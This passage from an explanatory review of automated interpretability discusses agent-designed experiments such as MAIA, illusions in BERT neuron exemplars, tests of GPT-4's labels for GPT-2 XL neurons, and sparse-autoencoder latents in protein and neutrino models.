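**Adding the concept to a neutral scene**, such as a boat to an empty car park, tests whether the concept is enough to activate the neuron, whereas removal tests only whether the neuron needs it in a particular scene. If the neuron responds weakly to the added boat, it may also need water, or the network may not recognise a badly pasted boat. Photographs of real boats on trailers would help distinguish these explanations.

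A person or a second model that doesn't know the activations should check that each edit removed the boat and left the rest of the picture intact. Otherwise, selective checking can make a wrong label look right. Suppose a label is wrong and the activation falls in 10 of 20 edits for unrelated reasons. A researcher who inspects only the ten edits where it didn't fall may find fault with six and discard them. The activation then falls in 10 of the remaining 14 edits, or 71%, even though the label is still wrong.

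### An agent that designs the experiments

Planning such edits by hand is slow, even for one neuron. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann et al., 2024) introduces MAIA, a system that uses the language model GPT-4V to plan the edits. GPT-4V writes short programs that run experiments on a neuron.

MAIA decides for itself which experiments to run, but a typical investigation goes like this:

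1. It retrieves the 15 pictures from ImageNet's validation set that activate the neuron most and forms a hypothesis about what they share.
2. It writes prompts for new pictures, which Stable Diffusion draws, or instructions for changing a picture, which the editing model InstructPix2Pix carries out.
3. It runs the pictures through the network and receives each activation, along with a copy of the picture that highlights the most active region.
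4. It records the results, revises the hypothesis and plans another experiment, or stops and writes a description and a short label.

For one of the published neurons, MAIA generated images of a pet and a child wearing bowties to check whether the neuron responds to the bowtie on different wearers. If only the child activated the neuron, "bowtie" would be an incomplete label at best. The next test is to change the bowtie and keep the wearer. Rott Shaham and colleagues tell MAIA to phrase such an edit as a replacement, for example "replace the bowtie with a plain shirt". If the activation falls, the child's face alone can't explain the response.

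But a plain shirt also makes the outfit less formal, so a neuron for formal clothes would pass both tests. Replacing the bowtie with a long necktie would distinguish the two explanations, since a neuron for formal clothes should keep firing. MAIA has the tools to make this swap, but the language model first has to propose formal clothes as a rival explanation.

Editing also lets MAIA try combinations that are almost impossible to photograph. In another experiment, it added antelope horns to a horse. Ordinary photographs can't easily show whether a neuron responds to the horns or to antelopes, because the horns nearly always appear with the rest of the animal.

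Rott Shaham and colleagues recommend replacing an object rather than removing it because their editing model often mishandled removal instructions. It left the object in place, removed the wrong one, or changed too much or too little of the picture. The image generator had similar trouble when asked for a flagpole without a flag. Zaigrajew and colleagues later used removal instructions, which MAIA's prompt forbids, with a newer editing model, and some objects still stayed in place.

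To reduce confirmation bias, MAIA can ask a new instance of GPT-4V, without the earlier experiments in its context, to describe the highlighted regions. This is close to the independent check described above, but it doesn't verify the whole edit. If the editing model removes the lake's water along with the boat, a description of one highlighted region may not mention the missing water. Rott Shaham and colleagues say that MAIA still needs human supervision to avoid confirmation bias and drawing conclusions from too few images.

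### Neurons with known answers

To check MAIA's labels against correct ones, Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 synthetic neurons from a model that finds objects named in a text prompt. The activation is the model's confidence that the object is present. Some neurons detect one concept, such as stripes, some detect either of two, such as trains or instruments, and some detect a concept only when another is present, such as a dog only when there is also a leash. This last kind has the same structure as the neuron that fires only for boats on water.

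Human judges saw the correct answer and two descriptions, and chose the description closer to the correct answer. For a neuron that detects tails, one description was "fluffy and textured animal tails" and another was "circular objects and animals". The judges preferred MAIA's descriptions to those of MILAN, the captioning model, in 73% of trials, and preferred descriptions by human experts, who could run the same experiments as MAIA, to MILAN's in 83%.

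In the direct comparison, they chose MAIA over the experts 53% of the time. Rott Shaham and colleagues give this figure a margin of error of 0.1 percentage points, but a margin that narrow would require nearly a million independent judgements. The experts labelled only a quarter of the neurons, so the result is best treated as a tie.

These percentages don't measure how many of MAIA's labels were right, because a judge has to choose one of the two descriptions even if both are poor. They also combine the three kinds of neuron, so they don't show whether MAIA found the leash as well as the dog. The synthetic neurons detect only simple concepts that the object-finding model can recognise, while a real neuron may respond to something harder to put into words.

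Rott Shaham and colleagues tested how well the labels predicted the activations of real neurons, using 100 from each of three image networks. For each label, a language model wrote seven prompts for pictures that should activate the neuron and seven for unrelated pictures, and an image generator made the pictures. The researchers pooled the prompts from all the labelling methods, and another language model picked the seven that best fitted each label and the seven that fitted it least. Pictures chosen for MAIA's labels activated the neurons more than those chosen for MILAN's in all three networks, and often about as much as those chosen for the experts' labels.

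The shared pool can expose an incomplete label, but only if another method has found the missing part. Suppose a neuron responds to trains and dogs, but one method labels it just "trains". The seven unrelated pictures used to test that label may include a dog from another method's prompts, which would activate the neuron strongly. If every method had labelled the water neuron "boat", the pool might contain no pictures of lakes without boats, and the mistake would go unnoticed.

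MAIA's labels were less accurate when Rott Shaham and colleagues removed either the exemplars or the ability to generate pictures. Replacing Stable Diffusion with a better generator, DALL-E 3, improved the labels. So both the quality of the pictures and the language model's choice of experiments limited MAIA.

### Dogs and their backgrounds

Another experiment is more relevant to correlated features. Rott Shaham and colleagues used a dataset of generated pictures in which each of four dog breeds usually appears against a particular background. The pairings change in the test pictures, so a network that has learned to rely on the background makes mistakes. They selected the 50 most informative neurons in the last layer and asked MAIA which ones responded to a breed regardless of the background. MAIA chose 22, and they trained a new classifier on only those.

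| Neurons the classifier used | Accuracy on the test pictures |
|---|---|
| All 512 (original network) | 73.1% |
| The 50 most informative | 77.9% |
| 22 of the 50, chosen at random | 70.5% |
| 22 chosen by a standard statistical method | 75.7% |
| 23 chosen from MILAN's descriptions of exemplars | 78.6% |
| 23 chosen from GPT-4V's descriptions of exemplars | 69.0% |
| 22 chosen by MAIA | 83.7% |

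GPT-4V did no better than chance when it only described exemplars. MAIA uses the same language model and did much better, which suggests that the experiments made the difference. Accuracy varied by about five percentage points across random selections, much less than MAIA's lead over them. But the table gives only one selection by MAIA, and a gain in accuracy doesn't show that it judged every neuron correctly. The statistical method reached 86.5% with 22 neurons when it could use pictures that showed the breeds equally often against each background, so MAIA's main advantage was that it didn't need such pictures.

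### Cost and open models

Running MAIA on every neuron in a large network would be expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes a rerun with the newer model GPT-4o that cost about $65 for 100 neurons of a ResNet-50 and $116 for 100 neurons of a vision transformer. About 10 of the ResNet neurons and 20 of the transformer neurons got no description on the first attempt and needed another. Three open models failed in MAIA's role. They wrote code that wouldn't run, lost track of the pictures in long prompts, and accepted only one picture at a time.

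Rott Shaham and colleagues also found that open models lagged well behind GPT-4V, although their first experiments suggested that further training might help. In 2025, Camuñas and colleagues presented OpenMAIA, a version of MAIA based on open-source models. Like MAIA, it chooses exemplars, generates or edits pictures, and uses the activations to revise a hypothesis. Zaigrajew and colleagues criticise both agents as complex and hard to interpret. The fixed loop in their own method, LINE, is easier to follow, but they ran the removal test after the search, so a failed removal couldn't change the label.

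*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) presents a later agent that builds on MAIA's programming interface. The agent can reuse results from earlier experiments in new ones, and it also edits pictures to create controlled pairs. With either agent, a researcher could ask for all four boat-and-water pictures and the controls instead of letting the language model choose the experiments.

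### Naming only the concepts a classifier needs

One way to make this kind of testing practical is to label fewer units. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) builds concept bottleneck models, which are classifiers that convert an input into a set of concepts and use only those concepts to make a prediction. The concepts are latents from a sparse autoencoder and have no names at first. In each round, the method finds where the small classifier's predictions differ most from those of a more opaque one, and adds the latent that best accounts for the difference.

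Naming comes last, when only a few dozen latents are left. Stammer and colleagues use an agent like MAIA to produce a first set of names. They argue that the usual method, which picks the word with the highest CLIP similarity, takes little compute but often gets a concept's boundaries wrong. An agent can change an object's colour and keep its shape, or the reverse, to test which one a latent responds to.

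At the GPT-4o rerun's cost per latent, labelling 36 latents would cost about $23 to $42, compared with $6,500 to $11,600 for a dictionary of 10,000. The savings could pay for more pictures and controls per latent. The five research questions in *AnyBottle* cover topics such as the classifier's accuracy, how many concepts it needs and how coherent they are, but not how often the agent's names are right. The evidence for the naming step therefore comes mainly from work on MAIA.

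Stammer and colleagues recommend that a person check every name, which is practical for a few dozen concepts but not for thousands. They also point out that a classifier may rely on a well-named concept for the wrong reason. In a skin-lesion classifier, for example, "ruler" might be the right name for a latent. Editing rulers in and out of the pictures would confirm the name, but it takes medical knowledge to see that a ruler is not a symptom.

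## Labels for language-model neurons retested

Labels for the neurons of language models should be easier to test than labels for image-model neurons, because anyone can swap a word in a sentence without the editing model needed to swap the bowtie in a photograph. The best-known labels, which GPT-4 wrote in 2023, did badly when other researchers tried them on new sentences. An earlier study of the language model BERT had already shown how exemplars can mislead.

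### One neuron, three patterns

BERT can turn a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, treated each number as a neuron's activation and looked for exemplars in four collections: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and sentences from online novels. Together these contained 624,712 sentences. For neuron 221, the top sentences from three of the collections have nothing obvious in common:

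| Collection | What the printed exemplars are about |
|---|---|
| Quora questions | the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages | an event, with its date at the start |
| Novels | someone taking an object out of a briefcase, pocket or coat |

Someone who had seen only the Quora questions might have labelled the neuron "the meaning of songs". All nine printed sentences name a person, band or organisation, so names may affect the neuron's activation, but many sentences that are not among the exemplars also contain such names.

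Bolukbasi and colleagues annotated sets of ten sentences to find out how common such patterns are. They knew which collection a set came from, but not whether it consisted of exemplars or random sentences. Some of the exemplars belonged to random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all the neurons.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
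| Highest activations of a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Highest activations of a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| At random | 29 | 14% |

On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the collections. Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern in BERT is no evidence that a neuron is a special unit. (In Network Dissection's test on an image network, random mixtures lost most of the concept detectors.)

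The explanation is geometric. Each sentence can be pictured as a point in a space, with similar sentences close together. A neuron ranks the points from one side of the space to the other. If the furthest Quora question happens to be about a song, its neighbours are probably about songs too, and they come next in the ranking. Wikipedia's sentences lie in another part of the space, where the furthest point has different neighbours. Any direction will lead to some group of similar sentences, in which the annotator sees a pattern.

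Bolukbasi and colleagues found support for each part of this account. A simple classifier told the collections apart with high accuracy, and exemplars that shared a pattern resembled one another much as close neighbours do. A few unusual sentences also dominated the Quora results, but the illusion persisted without them. The 1% of questions furthest from the rest filled 48% of all top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was an exemplar for 56 neurons. The annotators also contributed, since one found almost three times as many patterns per set as another.

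Some neurons follow the same feature in all four collections. The researchers sorted each collection's sentences into five groups by activation and counted how often 915 common words and word pieces appeared in each group. For 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups in every collection. Chance would produce this about once in 13 million pairs if the collections were independent. But within a single collection, between 23% and 30% of pairs showed a steady trend, so most of these trends did not hold in all four.

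A label based on one probing dataset is therefore a claim about that dataset until someone tests it on another. Pooling the datasets may not help. In 62% of comparisons between two datasets, the ranges of the top ten activations did not overlap, so all the exemplars in a pooled list would come from one of the two. Inspecting each dataset separately and then testing the competing labels on the same scale is better. If questions about songs and sentences about dated events activate neuron 221 equally, neither label is complete.

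### GPT-4 labels 307,200 neurons

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) labelled every feed-forward neuron in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each. They ran GPT-2 XL on many text excerpts. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 the excerpts that activated it most, with the activation for each token (a word or part of a word), and GPT-4 wrote a short label. GPT-4 then used the label to predict the neuron's activations on other excerpts. The label's simulation score measures how closely these predictions match the real activations.

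*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) gives the numbers as 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens, of which GPT-4 saw the top five. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) gives them as 50,000 excerpts and the top 20.

Most labels scored poorly, with an average of 0.15 according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024). A correlation of 0.15 accounts for only about 2% of the variation in activations. OpenAI reported in a summary of its own paper that over 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues later counted about 1,700 such neurons, or 0.6% of the total. Scores were lower in deeper layers and in larger models. Labels written by people scored higher than GPT-4's, but still low.

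Bills and colleagues also checked the correlation against a more expensive measure, based on the model's output:

ablation score = 1 − D(predicted) / D(average)

Here D(predicted) is how much the model's next-token probabilities change when the predicted activations replace the real ones, and D(average) is how much they change when the neuron returns its average activation for every token. If D(predicted) is 0.02 and D(average) is 0.08, the score is 0.75. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a prediction no more useful than the average scores 0. Atkinson and Feucht report that the correlation was a reasonable substitute. But a high ablation score shows only that the predicted activations preserve the neuron's effect, which the label may not describe.

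Bills and colleagues also looked for directions that would be easier to label than neurons. They started with a random direction, had GPT-4 label it, adjusted the direction to fit GPT-4's predictions more closely, and repeated the labelling and adjustment. In layer 10, the directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for neurons. This comparison favours the directions because they were adjusted to raise this score. A fairer comparison would use text from another collection.

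### Strong activations and random text

A simulation score depends heavily on the test text. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the two versions of the score that Bills and colleagues used. One uses five random excerpts, and the other adds five with very high activations. Random excerpts represent ordinary text, but most neurons fire so rarely that a small sample may contain nothing to predict. According to Atkinson and Feucht, scores were higher on the mixed excerpts.

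Suppose a neuron outputs 10 for "stop" after "don't" and 0 for every other token, and GPT-4 labels it "the word 'stop'". One token in 10,000 is "stop", and one in five of those follows "don't". All excerpts have 64 tokens, and each of the top five contains "don't stop" once.

| Test text | Score for "the word 'stop'" |
|---|---|
| Five top and five random excerpts | 1 in about 95% of tests |
| Five random excerpts | cannot be calculated in over 99% of tests |
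| A very large random sample | 0.45 |

The mixture usually gives a perfect score because no other "stop" appears in its 640 tokens. The neuron almost never fires in five random excerpts, so the correlation is usually undefined because one variable is constant. Only the large sample shows that the label is too broad.

This example is invented, but Bills and colleagues did find a "don't stop" neuron and noticed that GPT-4's labels were often too broad. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) explains that the mixture penalises underestimates more than overestimates. This is the reverse of the weakness of CoSy's scores, which barely penalise a label that is too narrow.

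Selecting neurons by their score adds a further bias. Lee and colleagues wrote new labels with GPT-4 and scored them with a weaker model, GPT-3.5. The new labels averaged 0.12 for randomly chosen neurons and only 0.23 for neurons whose original labels had scored above 0.35. The weaker model probably explains part of the drop, but chance must also have raised some of the original scores, as it did for the winning labels in LINE's search.

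### Days of the week

Huang and colleagues tested a sample of 300 labels from those that had scored at least 0.8, where a failure would be most informative. They looked for text that fits the label but leaves the neuron inactive, and for text that activates the neuron but doesn't fit the label.

For the first kind, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the label and wrote a sentence containing each. For the second, the researchers searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each passage fit the label. The researchers checked the sentences by hand and removed the wrong or ambiguous ones.

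One neuron was labeled "days of the week". "Wednesday" activated it in a sentence about a weekly music class, but "Thursday" did not in a sentence about grocery shopping, and "Philadelphia", which isn't a day, did. Huang and colleagues noticed that a neuron with this label also fired consistently on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and that the days it missed did not follow "on". The label left out the word "on" and some of the words that could follow it.

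Across the 300 labels, average precision (the share of matching text that activated the neuron) was 0.64. Average recall (the share of activating text that matched the label) was 0.50. A label with these results might have 25 matching sentences, of which 16 activate the neuron, and another 16 sentences that activate it without matching. The F1-score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × 16 / (25 + 32) ≈ 0.56

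This was also the average F1-score in the study. Labels paired with random neurons scored 0.00, so GPT-4's labels contained information about their neurons. But within this high-scoring group, the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, so a higher simulation score did not indicate a better label.

The test is strict in counting any activation above zero, even though GPT-4 wrote the labels from the strongest activations. If a neuron responds strongly to days and very weakly to many other words, each of those other words counts against the label. Reporting recall separately for weak and strong activations would show how much this matters.

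Some errors, though, suggest a better label. GPT-4 labelled one neuron "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". When the researchers changed adjectives to their opposites, such as "minor" to "major" or "tiny" to "enormous", the neuron responded about as much to the new sentences. "The size of a change" would fit both sets of sentences, while GPT-4's label fits only the small changes. The researchers read 100 labels with errors of this kind and found that at least six had missed an opposite.

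Other labels are too vague to test without interpretation. More than 30% of the full set contain the phrase "related to". One label reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", and it is unclear whether a question mark should activate the neuron. Huang and colleagues suggest that labels might be better written in a formal language such as a programming language.

### Swapping Wednesday for Sunday

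The second test swaps activations between prompts, as in the earlier example about the year after 2023. One of the tasks for time expressions gives the model a prompt such as "Yesterday was Wednesday. Today is", which it should continue with "Thursday".

If the "days of the week" neuron represents the day that the model uses, setting it to its activation on "Sunday" should change the answer from "Thursday" to "Monday". Huang and colleagues don't report this result for the neuron, but they found no task in which changing a single neuron altered the model's behaviour as expected.

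They therefore swapped the activations of many neurons at once. They chose six kinds of concept, including numbers, verbs and locations, which covered about 80,000 labels. For each task, they selected between 1% and 100% of the neurons by one of three methods and measured how often the answer changed as expected over 256 pairs of prompts:

- Neurons chosen by GPT-4's labels did about as well as neurons chosen at random, except for numbers, where they did better.
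- Neurons chosen because they responded to the concept's words and not to others did far better than both.

In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that responded most selectively accounted for 80% of the effect. That 20% is still 1,280 neurons, so information about the concept was spread across many neurons.

This test could fail a neuron whose label is accurate, because both prompts in the measured swaps contained an example of the concept. If a neuron fired equally on all seven days, "days of the week" would describe it perfectly, but swapping its activation would change nothing. Its activation might still carry information to later layers that the word is a day, but not which day. Replacing that activation with one from a sentence about, say, a college would test this.

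But the objection doesn't explain why the labels did so much worse than direct measurement. Neurons chosen by their responses did change the answers, so suitable neurons existed and the labels mostly failed to identify them. Direct measurement did have some advantage, because it could use activations on the test prompts themselves.

### Newer labelling models, familiar scores

These results concern labels that GPT-4 wrote in 2023 for a small model. Feldhus and Kopf list later studies that used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini and Llama 3.1 to write labels, mostly for sparse autoencoder latents. Labelling has also become much cheaper. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

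The scoring has changed less. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) still includes the simulation score from 2023, with Gemini Flash predicting activations from 0 to 10, and concludes that scores vary mostly because of choices in the labelling and scoring procedure. A newer score of 0.5 for latents, compared with the old 0.15 for neurons, would therefore not show that labels had improved. A better comparison would be to have a current model relabel the same 300 GPT-2 XL neurons and then repeat both of Huang and colleagues' tests.

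A high average label score may not show that the network learned anything. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR conference, compares latents from trained language models with latents from models whose weights are random. In many settings, the two had similar label scores, possibly because a random network still receives different numbers for different words. A latent can therefore respond reliably to "stop" even if the network was never trained. The label would be right, but it would describe the input text rather than anything the network learned. As with the infant model's "rug" neuron, researchers need to compare their results with an untrained network.

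Better labels also don't help if the units themselves are badly chosen. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data with known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Real language models may differ from this artificial setup, but the result suggests that a convincing label isn't enough reason to treat a latent as a concept.

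### Labels for a unit's effect

Labels based on input text leave out what a neuron does. OpenAI illustrates this with a neuron that fires on full stops, which might make the model start the next word with a capital letter or might help it count sentences. The label "full stops" would be correct in both cases but wouldn't distinguish between them.

An output-based label describes how a unit affects the model's output. In a simple version, a researcher raises the unit's activation and records which words become more likely. If many of those words are capitalised, a language model might propose the label "start a new sentence". Feldhus and Kopf cite a 2025 paper in which Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied such labels for units in GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They tested labels against inputs by comparing activations on text with and without the concept, and against outputs by changing the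 activation to see whether the output matched the description. People also judged whether the effects matched the labels.

Many units may need a separate label for each side, since latents rarely scored high on both in the study by Arad and colleagues.

Output-based labels also have rival explanations. Raising an activation far beyond its normal range can produce effects that never occur in ordinary use, so the test should stay within that range. The words that become more likely may also have several things in common. If they include "The", "However" and "In", the unit may promote capitalized words in general or only words that begin sentences. Checking whether names such as "London" also become more likely would help to distinguish these explanations.

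Feldhus and Kopf describe MAPS, a 2025 method by Elhelo and Geva that analyzes attention heads without a probing dataset. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that move information between words. MAPS treats a head's weights as a table from input words to output words, then measures how strongly the table matches a relation such as country to capital. The illusion in BERT can't arise in the same way, because MAPS uses no exemplars. But the relations come from a predefined list, so a head that implements an unlisted one would go unnamed.

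### Several concepts for one unit

A single label can't cover a polysemantic neuron, however good the labelling model is. Feldhus and Kopf cite PRISM, a 2025 method by Kopf and colleagues that allows several descriptions per unit. The similarity between a unit's descriptions indicates how polysemantic it is. Kopf and colleagues applied the method to neurons in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 and to latents in other models. For comparison, they had people label polysemantic units with several concepts.

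Extra descriptions can raise recall considerably. For the label that matches 16 of 32 activating sentences, a second description that covers ten of the other 16 raises recall from 0.50 to 0.81. If the second description fits 14 new sentences in total, including those ten, precision also rises slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67 (26/39).

Several descriptions can all refer to a single concept that nobody has named, as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" did for vertical rails. Similarly, "small changes" and "large changes" would look like two concepts, although "the size of a change" covers both. The different descriptions of patterns in BERT may not reflect different concepts either, because they may simply come from different collections of text.

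The "days of the week" neuron could go either way. It may respond separately to days and internet platforms, or it may respond to certain names after "on". Small changes to the wording would tell these apart:

| Phrase | If it responds to days and to platforms | If it responds to names after "on" |
|---|---|---|
| on Thursday | high | high |
| every Thursday | high | low |
| on Facebook | high | high |
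| using Facebook | high | low |
| on Broadway | low | high |

The errors that Huang and colleagues describe support the prediction in the last column, but a neuron with this label was activated by the sentence about the music class, which contains "every Wednesday". The word "on" may therefore raise the activation without being necessary. If so, the activation for "every Thursday" should fall between the two predictions.

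## New features in protein and neutrino models

A model trained on amino acid sequences, or on light flashes recorded by a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice, might have learned something that experts don't know, which is the most demanding sense of "new". Anyone who reads English can judge whether "names after 'on'" describes a set of sentences, but few people could judge whether a label fits this kind of data. Researchers therefore have to compare a latent's activations with databases, simulations and, eventually, experiments.

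### Matching latents to a protein database

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. Protein language models learn from millions of these strings by predicting hidden letters from the others. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) studied a small version of one such model, ESM-2. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each of its six layers, turning the layer's 320 neurons into 10,240 latents. Each latent has an activation for every amino acid in a protein.

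The candidate labels were 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a curated protein database. Swiss-Prot marks, for example, which amino acids belong to a binding site or a domain (a section of the protein with its own structure or function). Simon and Zou matched latents to concepts on 25,000 proteins and checked the matches on another 25,000.

They scored each match with a modified F1-score, which combines the share of activated amino acids that carry the annotation with the share of annotated domains that contain at least one activated amino acid. Latent 7653 shows why they counted domains. It fires on two positions in tyrosine recombinase domains, which are hundreds of amino acids long, so it covers only 1.1% of the annotated amino acids, and its ordinary F1-score would be about 0.02. But it fires in all 45 of these domains in the test proteins and never outside them, so its modified score is 1.

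The modified score identifies the right region of the database but overstates how well the label fits. The label "tyrosine recombinase domain" suggests activity across hundreds of amino acids, but the latent is active at only two. Other labels are too narrow. Three latents were labeled "TonB-dependent receptor beta barrel", a barrel-shaped part of certain bacterial proteins. One responds only to these barrels and scores 0.998. The other two respond to beta barrels in general but still score 0.793 and 0.611.

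A latent counted as matching a concept if it scored above 0.5 on both sets of proteins. Up to 2,548 latents per layer did, compared with at most 46 neurons. The latents covered up to 143 concepts, compared with 15 for neurons. Each layer has 32 times as many latents as neurons, so the gap is smaller in percentage terms, with about 25% of latents and 14% of neurons matching a concept.

Having more units doesn't explain the matches. When Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights and trained new autoencoders on it, none of the new latents matched a Swiss-Prot concept, although hundreds responded to a particular amino acid. This result is stronger than the label scores for language-model latents, which often failed to separate trained networks from random ones.

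### Labels for the latents that matched nothing

Swiss-Prot's concepts matched less than 20% of the latents across the layers. The others aren't necessarily discoveries, because biological databases are far from complete. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that a major database of motifs (short functional patterns) contained only about 350 in 2025, because identifying one by experiment takes a lot of work.

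Simon and Zou used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to label latents without a match. They chose 1,200 latents at random and gave Claude about 40 proteins for each, with activations ranging from zero to the latent's maximum. The input included each protein's database entry and the amino acids that activated the latent. Claude wrote a description and a one-sentence summary of each latent, then used them to predict the latent's highest activation in other proteins. The predictions had a median correlation of 0.72 with the real values, and were almost as good for latents that matched Swiss-Prot poorly as for those that matched it well.

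This looks much better than the average of 0.15 for GPT-4's labels of language-model neurons, but the tests differ. About three quarters of the proteins in each test activated the latent, and a random sample would probably contain far fewer. Claude also had the database entries of the test proteins, so it could often recognise a protein family by name. It predicted only one number per protein, so the test doesn't check whether the label identifies the right amino acids.

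The database entries also limit how new the labels can be. Claude described latent 8386 as a detector of the hexapeptide beta helix, a coiled shape that Swiss-Prot doesn't annotate but that biologists had already named.

### A missing label in protein B2GFH1

If a latent fires on a protein without the expected annotation, the latent may be responding to something else, or the database may be missing a label. Simon and Zou found a missing label with latent 939, which fires on a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a motif found in a large family of enzymes. Every protein that activated it strongly had a Nudix annotation in Swiss-Prot except B2GFH1. In that protein, the region around the activated amino acid closely resembled the annotated motifs, and the protein's entry in another database, InterPro, mentioned a Nudix motif.

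InterPro's entry therefore supports the missing label by confirming that B2GFH1 has the motif somewhere, but it doesn't show that the latent fired in the right place. InterPro and ESM-2 are also not fully independent, because InterPro assigns motifs largely by comparing a protein's sequence with known patterns, and ESM-2 learns from sequences too. If part of B2GFH1's sequence still resembled a Nudix box but no longer functioned as one, both could be wrong in the same way.

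Simon and Zou confirmed the label in a database but not in a laboratory. To confirm it in a laboratory, biochemists would produce the protein and test whether it breaks down the compounds that Nudix enzymes act on. The amino acid that activates latent 939 helps to bind a metal ion, so they would then replace that amino acid and check whether the enzyme stops working.

Simon and Zou also used latent 436 to find a protein-cutting domain that Swiss-Prot had missed but other databases had recorded. Another latent, 9046, fires on bacterial enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. Most of these enzymes have no annotated binding sites, so Simon and Zou used the sites in one annotated protein to suggest where the others bind a sugar compound and magnesium. No database confirmed these positions, and they say validating them needs further work.

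Three examples are too few to estimate how often a false positive is really a missing label. To measure that, one could collect every unannotated protein that strongly activates a matched latent and count how many of them InterPro confirms. Unannotated proteins that come from the same families but don't activate the latent would serve as controls.

Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, also describe protein latents as a source of hypotheses about biological mechanisms. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* comes closer to the strongest sense of "new". It examined a model that predicts the melting temperature of nanobodies (small antibody fragments), which is the temperature at which they lose their shape. Some latents linked to high melting temperatures fired on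 known stabilising features, such as certain chemical bonds, but also on amino acids that nobody had characterised as stabilising. The paper calls these amino acids candidates. Replacing one and measuring the melting temperature again would directly test whether it stabilises the nanobody.

### Steering a protein model

Simon and Zou also tested whether latents affect the model's predictions by steering some that fire on a simple, known pattern. In collagen, every third amino acid is glycine, and three latents fire on glycines in such repeats.

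The researchers gave the model a short sequence with a glycine near the start and a hidden amino acid three places later. Raising the three latents at only the visible glycine made the model more likely to predict glycine at the hidden position. In longer sequences, the effect continued through several repeats, weakening each time. For comparison, the researchers raised three latents that respond to glycine anywhere. This changed the prediction at the visible glycine but not at the hidden position, so the effect was specific to the repeating pattern.

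Glycine repeats are easy to test because the correct result is known. For an unexplained latent, nobody knows in advance which prediction should change, and almost any strong steering will change some prediction. Simon and Zou acknowledge that steering more complex concepts is harder for this reason. Even a clear effect on ESM-2's predictions would not show that a real protein behaves the same way.

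### Clean events in a neutrino detector

Features in a second scientific model faced stricter tests, but physicists already knew the ones that passed. The IceCube detector in Antarctica records light produced when neutrinos, very light particles that rarely interact with matter, collide with the ice. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) studied PolarBERT, a model that condenses the pulses of light from one event into 256 numbers. A small output network, the direction head, uses only these numbers to estimate where the neutrino came from. The events were simulated, so the true directions were known.

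A sparse autoencoder turned the 256 numbers into 1,024 latents. The researchers then looked for latents that track event quality. The detector flags some pulses as "auxiliary", meaning it stored them in less detail and they are more likely to be noise. The researchers called an event clean if auxiliary pulses made up less than 5% of its pulses and less than 5% of its total charge, a measure of brightness.

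Each candidate label had to pass three checks:

1. Association. The latent's activation has to separate events with the concept from events without it, with an AUC of at least 0.75. The researchers ranked latents on one set of events and measured the AUC again on another.
2. Selectivity. The AUC has to hold up when the two groups match on other properties, including the number of pulses, the total charge and the neutrino's true direction.
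3. Causal relevance. Changing the latent has to change the output of a particular head by more than changing similar latents does.

The second check matters because noisy events also tend to be dim, so a latent that responds only to brightness could seem to detect clean events, much as the water neuron seemed to detect boats.

The study lists the 13 leading candidates for "clean" and "auxiliary-dominated" events. The table shows five of them, with results from the first set of events. "Enrichment" is how much more common the concept is among the top 1% of the latent's activations than in the whole sample.

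| Latent | Label tested | AUC | Lowest AUC after matching | Enrichment | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | clean | 0.913 | 0.818 | 15.4 | passed |
| 1006 | clean | 0.698 | 0.699 | 14.9 | passed as secondary |
| 946 | clean | 0.601 | 0.510 | 15.2 | rejected |
| 195 | auxiliary | 0.832 | 0.827 | 7.1 | passed |
| 261 | auxiliary | 0.661 | 0.642 | 19.0 | rejected |

Only latents 640 and 195 reached an AUC of 0.75. Both stayed above that threshold on the second set of events (0.911 and 0.840) and after matching there (0.787 and 0.854). Latent 1006 missed the threshold, but the researchers kept it as a secondary result because its AUC persisted after matching. They rejected nine of the remaining ten. The tenth, latent 973, also failed the selectivity check, but they kept it for a separate reason described below.

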